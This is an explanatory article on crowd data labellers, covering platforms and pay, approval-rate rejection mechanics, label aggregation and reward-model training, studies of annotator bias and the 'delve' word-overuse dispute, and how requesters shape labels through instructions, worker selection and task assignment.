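# Crowd labellers' influence on trained models, their organising and their working conditions

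## Who labels training data, and how does a label enter a model?

Crowd labellers attach labels, ratings or preferences to data for pay, usually online and often paid per task. Many AI models are trained on their work. A labeller may mark the pedestrians in a street photograph, decide whether a comment is abusive, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. A training procedure then adjusts a model until its output resembles those judgments. The company or researcher who posts the work and receives the results is called the requester.

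Much of the trade follows a pattern that Amazon set in November 2005, when it launched Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters offered small tasks to anyone willing to do them. Silberman and Irani write in *Operating an employer reputation system* that Amazon's engineers first built the system for the company's own staff to find duplicate entries in its product catalogue, which their software could not do. Amazon then opened it to outsiders under the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence".

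Labellers today find work through open task platforms, vendors and outsourcing firms. On an open platform, workers choose tasks from a public list. Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor sign up contractors and supply their labour to AI developers. Outsourcing firms such as Sama have staff work in offices and sell the client a managed service. These categories can overlap. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, as running much like the open platform Mechanical Turk, except that it offers only labelling.

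In late 2026, spending on data labelling goes mainly to vendors. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Mercor, a vendor that places doctors, lawyers and writers with AI developers, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, according to press reports of a company financial document relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The same reports say that about 91% of this revenue came from makers of large general-purpose models and that Mercor passed roughly two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

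Revenue and membership figures are poor guides to the number of people involved. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Amazon once claimed that Mechanical Turk had 500,000 workers, but outside estimates collected by Silberman and Irani ranged from about 7,300 workers whom a requester could reach to about 50,000 active workers.

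Most of the research concerns Mechanical Turk, a defunct platform where scholars could post tasks themselves and read the workers' public forums. Its rules are therefore the best documented in the trade.

### From posting to payment

A requester on Mechanical Turk first described a task, which Amazon called a Human Intelligence Task (HIT), and set a price. One listing that Silberman and Irani reproduce offered four cents for finding images of real estate agents, with 136,725 such tasks available. Amazon charged the requester a further 20% to 45% of the payment.

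By default, any active worker could take the task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Selecting eligible workers*, the requester could restrict it by workers' country, the number of tasks they had completed, or the share of their past work that requesters had approved, and could hide it from anyone who didn't meet the requirements. A qualified worker who accepted the task could either submit an answer within the time limit or return the task unfinished, which brought neither pay nor penalty.

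The requester then either approved the submission, which released the payment, or rejected it, in which case the worker got nothing. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work automatically after at most 30 days.

Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, ownership of the labels passed to the requester "immediately upon your performance" of the task, whether or not the requester approved the work. A requester could therefore refuse to pay for a set of labels and still train a model on them. The agreement required "good cause" for a rejection, but in it Amazon also disclaimed any responsibility for resolving disputes. Amazon's technical guidance, *Approving and rejecting work*, advised requesters to reject only submissions that showed no effort at all and let them reverse a mistaken rejection within 30 days, but both relied on the requester's goodwill.

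*Taking A HIT* (2016), a study of 437 comments that workers posted about the participation agreement, identified rejection as a major risk of the job. It traced unfair rejections to poor task design, unclear instructions, technical faults and malicious requesters.

### The approval rate

A worker whose task was rejected lost the payment for it and also saw their approval rate fall. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *QualificationRequirement* defines this rate as the percentage of all the work a person has submitted that requesters approved. The guide to selecting workers describes it as if it covered only work done for the requester who sets the filter, but researchers and workers treat it as a single record across all requesters, which fits the formal definition. The system displayed 100% until a worker had submitted 100 tasks, so someone with ten early rejections would still show 100% after the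 99th submission and drop to 90% at the 100th.

A rejection lowers a worker's approval rate more when the worker has a shorter record. If one requester rejected 80 tasks in a single batch, a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections would fall from 100% to 1,000/1,080, or 92.6%. With 100,000 approved tasks, the worker would fall only to 99.9%.

*A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes requesters who rejected work in bulk when the results were not what they expected, which lowered the scores of both careful and careless workers.

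Whether 92.6% is a bad score depends on the filters that requesters set. Amazon's worked example uses a minimum of 95%. Behavioural scientists often ask for 95% and at least 100 approved tasks, according to CloudResearch, a company that sells research-recruitment services. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reviews the literature on language processing and finds minimums of 95%, 98% and 99% recommended or used. Our worker with 1,000 approved tasks now falls below all of these minimums, while the veteran meets them.

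Requesters had some reason to demand high approval rates. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) asked 216 workers to mark every mention of two named entities in a text and 224 workers to rate sentences for sentiment, grouping the workers in each task by approval rate and experience. Fewer than a quarter of those with approval rates below 99% met the standard for good work on the first task, and their sentiment ratings were also consistently poor. Each subgroup had only about 15 people, so the percentages are rough, but both tasks showed the same pattern. Many requesters also required 5,000 or more approved tasks, but Kummerfeld found that they could lower this to 2,500 without losing much quality. Kummerfeld acknowledges that the results could encourage stricter approval filters, which would leave workers more exposed to unfair rejection.

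A worker with 80 rejections needs 7,920 approved tasks to return to a 99% approval rate. The worker above would therefore need 6,920 more, with no further rejections. Kummerfeld estimates from workers' forum posts that a task takes about 140 seconds on the way to the first 5,000. At that pace, the additional tasks would take about 270 hours. The worker would get back to 95% after about 20 hours and spend the other 250 on tasks whose requesters accept a rate between 95% and 99%.

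### From several labels to one target

Requesters who train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, often buy several labels for each item and combine them into one training target. The method of combining them is called aggregation, and the choice of method can change the target.

Suppose three people judge whether a comment is abusive, and one says yes while two say no. A majority vote labels the comment "not abusive" and discards the disagreement. Averaging the votes gives a label of one-third, which keeps the disagreement and trains the model to assign a one-third probability that the comment is abusive.

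A third approach weights each labeller by estimated accuracy. Its standard form comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 for cases in which nobody knows the right answers. The procedure starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote on every item. It measures how often each labeller agrees with them, recomputes the answers with more weight on the labellers who did well, and repeats both steps until the figures settle. Say it ends by rating the lone dissenter as right 90% of the time and the other two as right 60% of the time, and say that abusive and harmless comments are equally common. The odds that the comment is abusive are then

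$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4,$$

or a probability of 80%. The same three labels have produced targets of 0, 0.33 and 0.8. The last figure holds only if the labellers err independently. If the two who said no share a misunderstanding of the instructions, the formula counts one mistake twice.

Aggregation can also determine who gets paid. Silberman and Irani describe a common piece of requester software that posts a task to two workers, pays both if they agree, and otherwise posts it to a third. It then pays the two in the majority and withholds payment from the dissenter, whose answer it treats as wrong. In the example above, the most accurate of the three labellers would lose the fee, and their approval rate would fall slightly.

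During training, the classifier computes a probability for the comment, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to bring that probability closer to the target. This is repeated over the whole dataset, so a single wrong label has little effect, but the classifier learns an error that recurs across thousands of labels.

### From preferences to a reward model

Reasonable people may disagree about which of two answers to a question is better, for example when the question is how to console a friend, so the comparison has no true label. Chatbot developers therefore collect preference labels, for which a labeller sees a prompt and two candidate answers and reports which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer uses these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the chatbot to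 produce answers that score highly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual link between scores and labels, the Bradley-Terry model. If *r* is the score that the reward model gives an answer to prompt *x*, the probability that a labeller prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives *e*²/(*e*² + *e*), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would choose the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores.

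Training compares this prediction with the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks the first answer, training widens the gap a little, in proportion to the 0.27 by which the prediction fell short of certainty. If the labeller picks the second, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. The unexpected label therefore changes the reward model almost three times as much as the expected one.

Careless labels have a different effect from dissenting ones. Liu and colleagues model an inattentive labeller as someone who sometimes flips a coin. If labellers do this on a fifth of all items, the first answer in the example wins about 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the gap that best fits the data shrinks from 1 to 0.78. The reward model still ranks the two answers in the same order, but it learns a weaker preference than people hold. Coin-flipping is a mild assumption, since tired people may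 also fall back on a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, and those errors would not average out.

The reward model then scores answers that no labeller has seen, so a limited number of comparisons can shape everything a chatbot writes. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly using the preference pairs.

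Vendors increasingly sell products other than labels. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes demand moving towards complete tasks, simulated working environments and verifiers, which check a model's attempt and determine whether it earns a reward. A professional who writes the scoring rules for such a task influences every attempt the verifier grades, so a mistake in the rules can affect all of them. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, after a check of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4%.

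### Who the labellers were

People often call labellers invisible or unacknowledged because papers and model documentation seldom record who they were. Papers also tend to omit the criteria workers had to meet to take part. Kummerfeld found that papers rarely reported how many approved tasks they required workers to have, and could cite only three recent papers that did.

Commercial secrecy partly explains why so little is known about this work. Privacy International reports that labellers in Kenya did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI, and worked on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" without learning what they were training. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Vendors also warn labellers against revealing much about their work, so the people best placed to describe it risk their income if they do.

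Other gaps in the data protect workers' privacy. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* notes that researchers commonly deleted Mechanical Turk workers' identification numbers because each was tied to the worker's Amazon account, and a simple search could turn up a full name, photographs and product reviews. If a published dataset omits these numbers without replacing them, nobody can tell whether a thousand labels came from a thousand people or from ten. Asking workers to describe themselves is also unreliable. In the paper's survey, nearly half of the workers said they had lied on demographic questions, often to protect their privacy.

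Recording who the labellers were matters most for preference labels. The standard model treats each label as a random draw from the opinions of a whole population, and without that record a developer cannot say which population the labels were drawn from.

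## How much do labellers' own judgments and habits show in the trained model?

Labellers can shape a model without meaning to. One may have a stricter idea of abuse than most people, another may phrase every question the same way, and a third may work so fast that they produce a tenth of the dataset. Researchers have found all three patterns in labels, but few have trained a model on those labels to see whether the effect carries over. It may not, because aggregation can cancel out one person's oddities before training. Training can also magnify a preference so slight that nobody noticed it in the labels.

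### Opinions on subjective items

Some disagreement between labellers comes from misread instructions or stray clicks. The rest, which researchers call human label variation, comes from sincere differences of view or real ambiguity in the item. The clearest examples are in labelling toxicity and hate speech. Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that conservative labellers, and labellers who scored higher for racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would tend to let through abuse of Black people and flag ordinary African American English, though this is a prediction, since the finding concerns the labels and not a trained model.

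Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, also measured labels only. They had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label 30 tweets each and then fill in questionnaires. The tweets came from a set of 140, of which the researchers had classified 50 as hate speech. Workers' politics, personality, moral integrity and sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with the researchers, and workers' traits also affected how many tweets they marked as hateful. The paper treats agreement with the researchers as accuracy, so a worker who sincerely disagreed about a borderline tweet would score as inaccurate.

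Broad demographic categories seem to explain labellers' judgments less well than beliefs do. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which people from 50 countries rated how hateful comments were. Ratings differed between countries, but they differed more between individuals. In another study from that year, 40 women and 40 men judged 400 German statements about women, and the two groups largely agreed, especially on the most extreme statements. A requester who recruits equal numbers of men and women, or spreads the work over many countries, may therefore still get a lopsided set of opinions.

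More recent work has turned to preference labels. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Position* by Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), found that labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the items in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error, so more than a fifth of all the items involved some real difference of judgment. They also found that training on aggregated preferences rewards a model as much for a decisive choice on items that divided the labellers as for one on items where everyone agreed.

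For example, suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If the developer collects one label per comparison, the reward model in the previous section learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which preserves the 60–40 split. If the developer takes the majority of five labels, the blunt answer wins 68% of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. With 101 labels per comparison, it would win about 98% of the time, and the 40% who preferred the gentle answer would have almost no influence on the model.

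A 2016 result comes closer to showing that labellers' opinions affect a trained model. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) report in *Whose Ground Truth?* that Waseem brought feminist and antiracist activists' views into hate-speech labels and obtained better-aligned models. But Waseem had sought those activists out, so the result reflects the power to select labellers as much as the labellers themselves.

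### When disagreement is only noise

Engineers have traditionally treated disagreement between labellers as error and removed it by aggregating their labels. This is sound for tasks with a right answer. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time.

*Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts* (Good, Nanis and Su, 2014) tested this on a factual task and also examined a model trained on the labels. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers six cents per abstract to highlight every mention of a disease, collected 15 workers' answers for each of 589 medical abstracts, and compared the results with experts' labels. They used the F score, which combines the share of highlighted phrases that were correct with the share of correct phrases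 that workers highlighted. Individual workers scored 0.78 on average. Combining several workers' answers raised the score to 0.87, but using more than about eight workers brought no further improvement.

The researchers then trained the same software once on the crowd's labels and once on the experts' labels. On new abstracts, the crowd-trained version scored 0.739 and the expert-trained version scored 0.785. Voting had removed most individual errors, and some of the remaining differences from the experts' labels may not have been errors. The experts had followed guidelines of nearly 1,000 words, while the workers received a shorter and somewhat different set of rules. If those rules led most workers to mark a phrase differently from the experts, even a fifteenth vote would not have removed the difference.

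The view that disagreement between labellers is noise holds better for tasks that leave less room for judgment. *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) compares how much room several well-known datasets leave. Tagging words as nouns or verbs leaves little, because linguistic rules determine most answers, though some words have more than one acceptable tag. Labelling toxicity leaves much more, because there is no single definition and even a detailed guideline may not remove individual differences. Stating a preference between two answers leaves the most, yet the usual format forces labellers to choose A or B. Voting is therefore a good way to remove scattered factual mistakes, but on questions of taste or values it removes minority views.

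### Recognisable habits

Labellers' habits show more in a dataset when they write text than when they click on an answer. Dataset builders have often paid workers to write the questions or sentences a model learns from, and a worker may fall into patterns. If someone tends to put the word "never" into false statements, for example, the model can learn to treat "never" as a sign that a statement is false, whatever the statement is about.

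In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect, which they called annotator bias. They trained BERT, then among the best language models available, on each of three datasets. Workers had written multiple-choice science questions for OpenBookQA and everyday-knowledge questions for CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they had written sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

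Researchers first added the writer's identification number to every example. The number would help a model only if a question's difficulty or answer was related to who wrote it. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could have been chance. A model without the number could often identify the writer from the text alone. It did so with F scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, though it did poorly on MNLI.

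The researchers then tested the models on work by writers left out of the training data. They removed five less productive writers from the OpenBookQA training data, tested the model on those writers' questions, and repeated this with four other groups of five. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Some of these test sets held only about 50 questions, but the drop appeared in all five. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

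Geva and colleagues also checked whether a writer's questions were simply hard, using the most productive writers. They moved between 10% and 30% of one person's questions into the training data and removed an equal number of other people's, which should have made little difference if difficulty were the cause. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. The models had been learning how particular people write, so testing them on questions by the same people had overstated their ability to answer questions. The researchers recommended drawing the test questions from workers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

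Labellers' habits remain detectable with methods newer than BERT, which is tiny by current standards. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each choice in writing. In the dataset they analyse most closely, one person chose "neutral" most often, another chose "contradiction" most often, and one wrote the longest explanations. The researchers turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the part that came from the item, and trained a classifier to identify who had written it. The classifier was right 56.5% of the time from a single response, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 responses by the same person.

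They also trained separate copies of two small chat models on each person's responses. These copies imitated that person more recognisably than a model given examples of the person's work in its prompt. A model can therefore learn one labeller's habits when it is trained on that labeller's responses alone. Commercial developers mix the work of many people, and most preference labels are choices without an explanation, so each one reveals much less about the person who made it. It is unknown how much a model trained on that mixture reflects any individual labeller.

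### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known claim about labellers' habits concerns vocabulary. In 2024 readers noticed that "delve" had become common in scientific writing and blamed ChatGPT. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward counted words in 26.7 million abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. It occurred 183 times per million words in abstracts they had ChatGPT-3.5 write. They identified 21 word forms with this pattern, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores".

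The popular explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is more common in the English of the people who judge chatbots' answers, such as Nigerian English, and that ChatGPT learned it from their preferences. Nobody has shown this. Juzek and Ward, who trace the explanation to a Guardian column by Alex Hern, searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and did not find the words they studied especially common in any variety. But this was a weak test, because most of the national collections contain about a million words. "Delve" occurs about 1.2 times per million words on Wikipedia, so a country that used it three times as often would be expected to supply three or four examples, too few to tell from chance.

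They had better evidence that the habit arises late in training. They compared the base model of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text, with the chat model, which was also fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with RLHF. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones to the base model, but noticeably more predictable to the chat model. Either the fine-tuning or the RLHF could account for this difference.

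Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspect words. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they clearly preferred the other version. Juzek and Ward suspect that by then many people associated the word with chatbots. ChatGPT's word choices were also changing. In abstracts by the newer GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell to 23 occurrences per million while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Anyone who attributes these preferences to a dialect would have to explain why one favoured word replaced another so quickly.

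In a later, larger experiment, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts and listed the words that the version with preference training used more. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts, each pair on the same subject, with many of these words in one abstract and few in the other. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between paired abstracts. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words.

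This result falls well short of confirming the popular story, though it is often taken to do so. The researchers removed every abstract containing "delve" or the other notorious words before the experiment, so the 52.4% doesn't measure a preference for "delve". They recruited no comparison group from the Global North, so the preference they found may have nothing to do with where participants lived. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and suggest other causes, including the participants' youth and the temptation to treat certain words as a sign of quality when skimming an unfamiliar text.

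The preference itself is also less certain than the reported significance suggests. The simple test that gives a significant result treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. It estimates the preference at 0.524, which they report as highly significant, but their test compares the estimate with zero rather than with 0.5, which would mean no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

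If the preference is real, its small size doesn't rule it out as a cause. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising a chatbot for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of writing answer *y*₁ instead of answer *y*₂ by

$$e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. With that gap, the chatbot becomes 2.6 times as likely to choose the wordier style over the plainer one if β is 0.1, and 6.8 times as likely if β is 0.05. So labellers could pass on a taste that none of them would recognise as their own.

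Evidence from other languages is mixed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that chat models overuse words for care, emphasis and importance in several languages, which a quirk of Nigerian English seems unlikely to explain. But *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that a model that learned word preferences from mostly English preference data might well carry them over into other languages as translations.

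Preference labels may also encourage whole turns of phrase. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that papers on language processing used "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019, and that the raters behind public preference datasets favoured answers containing it. They suspect that the format of the labels is the cause. A labeller who compares two short answers may find one such contrast elegant, but doesn't see it repeated throughout a long document.

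Some of these raters are AI models, though. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that humans judged the answers in the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, but GPT-4-class models judged those in UltraFeedback and Tülu 3. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in Mandarin in *Not X, but When*. They tracked a construction meaning "not X, but Y" through the training of five families of open models. It became more common during fine-tuning in all five, before any preference training, and rose again with preference training in the two families where they could check. In the Tülu 3 data, preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than rejected ones to contain it. Since AI judges chose those answers, crowd labellers cannot be directly responsible for that preference.

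None of these studies ran a proper test, which would mean having two groups of labellers judge the same answers, training a model on each group's choices, and comparing the models' vocabulary.

### A few people do much of the work

An individual's habits matter more when that individual supplies a large share of the data. The datasets that Geva and colleagues examined were heavily concentrated:

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share written by the top five |
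|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% |

One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. If everyone had written the same number of questions, any five people would have written 6% between them. The model was worst at recognising individual writers in MNLI, the largest dataset and the one with the work spread most evenly among writers. Geva and colleagues think MNLI's size and more even distribution may have made the model less sensitive to any one person, but the tasks also differed, and three datasets are too few to separate these effects.

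Work on the disease-labelling project was also unevenly divided. Of the 145 workers whom Good and colleagues employed, 23 labelled more than 100 abstracts each, while 65 labelled ten or fewer. The 23 must have done at least a quarter of the work. Relying on so few people was less risky here, because each worker had only one of the 15 votes on an abstract and the other workers could usually tell a disease from a gene.

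Preference labels offer less protection against one labeller's habits. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one labeller per item or publish a single combined judgment. If one person made 17% of the comparisons, about the busiest writer's share of CommonsenseQA, and always picked the longer answer, while everyone else was indifferent to length, longer answers would win 58.5% of the time. That is a stronger tilt than the 52.4% Juzek and Ward measured across hundreds of people. To match 52.4%, this person would need to make only about 5% of the comparisons.

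Majority voting limits a prolific labeller's influence only when the others have a reason to disagree. In this case, collecting three labels per comparison and taking the majority would make matters worse. The same person would still supply 17% of all labels but would now take part in 51% of the comparisons. In half of those, the other two labellers would split and leave the prolific one to decide, so longer answers would win about 63% of all comparisons.

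Requesters create much of this concentration. Geva and colleagues describe a common practice of screening workers, keeping a small group who do well, and having them produce examples in bulk.

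## How much of that influence belongs to those who instruct, select and assign labellers?

Requesters choose the categories, write the instructions, decide what counts as a mistake and set how much work each person does. Some researchers conclude that labels mostly reflect the requester's views and leave labellers little room for their own. On this account, studying labellers' opinions and habits would miss the main source of bias, which is the requesters.

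### Categories that come from the client

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, base this argument on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. In Sofia they followed a project for a client building facial recognition for phones. The client emailed instructions to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, and assign it an age band and one of seven ethnicities. None of the seven was Middle Eastern, although about 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell from a photograph that a person was over 65, the labeller managing the project zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear. None of the other labellers had asked him any questions about the project.

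A prospective client once asked a team at the Buenos Aires firm to count vehicles at a filling station and devise its own classes for them. The team agreed on five, added others such as pick-ups and SUVs, and worried about what the client expected. The firm's quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found more open conflict between requesters' categories and workers' views. They analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, most of them with labellers on three platforms in Venezuela and at an Argentine outsourcing firm. One requester asked workers to sort faces into racial groups that followed American usage and made little sense to many of them. A man on a hate-speech task said the requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark his work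 wrong if he labelled it that way. Another requester told workers not to treat an antisemitic image as racist. On all three platforms, workers chose from a fixed list and could not add to it or suggest changes.

These studies establish who had the authority to decide, but they are weaker evidence of how much the labels would have changed if workers had decided instead, because neither compared labels made under different instructions. Most labellers interviewed in the 2020 study found the categories obvious. Miceli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workers had come to see an arbitrary scheme as natural, but the workers may have agreed with it. If both complaints and agreement are treated as evidence of imposition, it is hard to say what would be evidence against it.

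Uniform categories also have a purpose. One trainer told Venezuelan workers that a self-driving car might crash into a police car if they labelled police cars as ordinary cars. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardisation isn't harmful in itself, but they object to letting commercial interests alone set the standard.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how instructions affected 14 language benchmarks for which crowd workers had written the examples. The sample examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, and workers reproduced them so often that the finished datasets over-represented them. Models trained on the data then did poorly on examples that didn't fit the patterns.

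Requesters therefore share the blame for the writing habits that Geva and colleagues found in crowd-written datasets. But if everyone working on a dataset reads the same instructions, those instructions can't explain the differences that let a model tell one writer from another.

### Picking out "good" workers

Requesters also influence labels by choosing workers. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters in the United States, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. Most knew little about who did their tasks and thought of the workers as the general public. They then filtered workers with a series of rough checks, which the researchers call proxies.

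Minimum approval rates varied widely, over the same range as in the research literature, and the minimum number of completed tasks ran from 50 to 1,000. Some requesters rejected anyone who finished much faster than their own team had in trials, although someone who draws boxes around objects all day will naturally be faster than a researcher who has drawn a few. One requester posted tasks during British, Australian and American working hours to attract workers from those countries, and believed that workers' writing revealed their ethnic background. Others relied on gut feeling.

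Rothschild and colleagues argue that these checks are unreliable because every requester applies them differently, and that nobody has shown they measure the quality of a person's work. The second criticism is too sweeping for approval rates, which predicted work quality in Kummerfeld's small experiment. It applies better when requesters treat the most common answer as correct and reject work that differs from it, even on questions of opinion.

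### Hidden questions and bonuses

After choosing workers, a requester can keep checking them. Miceli and Posada describe three automatic checks on the Venezuelan platforms. The software shows a worker the same item twice and checks whether the answer changes. It mixes in items that already have an approved answer. It also seems, from workers' accounts, to compare each answer with the most common one. Workers who do badly may lose access to the task or to the platform, and one set of instructions warned that people who gave poor answers would be "banned and not paid".

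These checks restrict labellers to different degrees. Repeating an item lets people give any opinion, provided they give it consistently, but comparing their answers with the majority's penalises dissent. Labellers have learned to avoid this penalty. Miceli and Posada found groups of workers sharing guides in Spanish that helped members stay close to the majority's answers, which will make the labels look more unanimous than the workers are.

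The effect of hidden questions with approved answers depends on which questions the requester picks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for such questions in preference labelling: the answer must be nearly certain, and the question must look like all the others. The first condition matters if, for example, a labeller must get at least nine of ten hidden questions right. If 95% of careful people would give the approved answer to each question, a careful labeller passes 91% of the time and someone flipping a coin passes 1% of the time, so the test measures attention. If careful people split 60–40 and the requester approves the majority's answer, a typical careful labeller passes only 5% of the time, because the test now mostly measures agreement with the requester.

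Liu and colleagues suggest choosing comparisons for which an existing reward model's predictions have the highest confidence. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the items in the top tenth by confidence. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, they compared these disguised questions with cruder ones that tell people to select a particular option. People who answered every hidden question correctly were also more accurate than everyone else on the ordinary questions, and the gap was larger with the disguised questions. So disguised questions are better at identifying careful workers, though the comparison doesn't show that they make workers more careful.

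A bonus is meant to encourage labellers to work carefully. The simplest scheme adds a fixed sum to the base pay of anyone who passes a set of hidden check questions. With more questions, the result depends less on luck, so a worker can safely ease off until they only just pass. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with measured quality works better. They compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see quality perfectly. With *n* checks, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks like 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the fixed bonus and like 1/*n* for the sliding one. If these rates hold for small numbers of checks, going from 25 to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 42% of what it was under the fixed bonus and to 25% under the sliding one.

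### Steering a model with honest labels

All these methods affect labellers' answers or who takes part. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, asked whether someone could steer a model without affecting either. In their set-up, a "collector" decides only which person judges which item. Everyone answers truthfully and judges a fixed number of items, every item gets a fixed number of judges, and the training procedure doesn't change. The collector must also meet any demographic quotas the design sets for each item.

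In their introductory example, Alice and Bob can each judge the safety of one of two chatbot answers, one about health and the other about politics. Alice tends to be the stricter of the two about health, and Bob about politics. Suppose, for illustration, that each calls 60% of answers unsafe on their strict topic and 20% on the other. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, the expected number of "unsafe" labels is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If they swap, it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. An auditor who counted participants, workloads and judges per item would see no difference between the two assignments.

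The collector gains nothing from knowing that someone is strict about everything. Let *m*ᵢₚ be 1 if person *i* judges item *p* and 0 otherwise, let *ŷ*ᵢₚ be the predicted judgment, and let *r*ᵢ be the person's fixed workload. Adding a general strictness *a*ᵢ to all of a person's predicted judgments changes the total to

$$\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}(\hat y_{ip}+a_i)=\sum_{i,p} m_{ip}\hat y_{ip}+\sum_i r_i a_i.$$

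The last term is the same for every assignment, because a strict person judges the same number of items whichever ones the collector assigns. The collector can therefore exploit only differences in how people judge different kinds of content.

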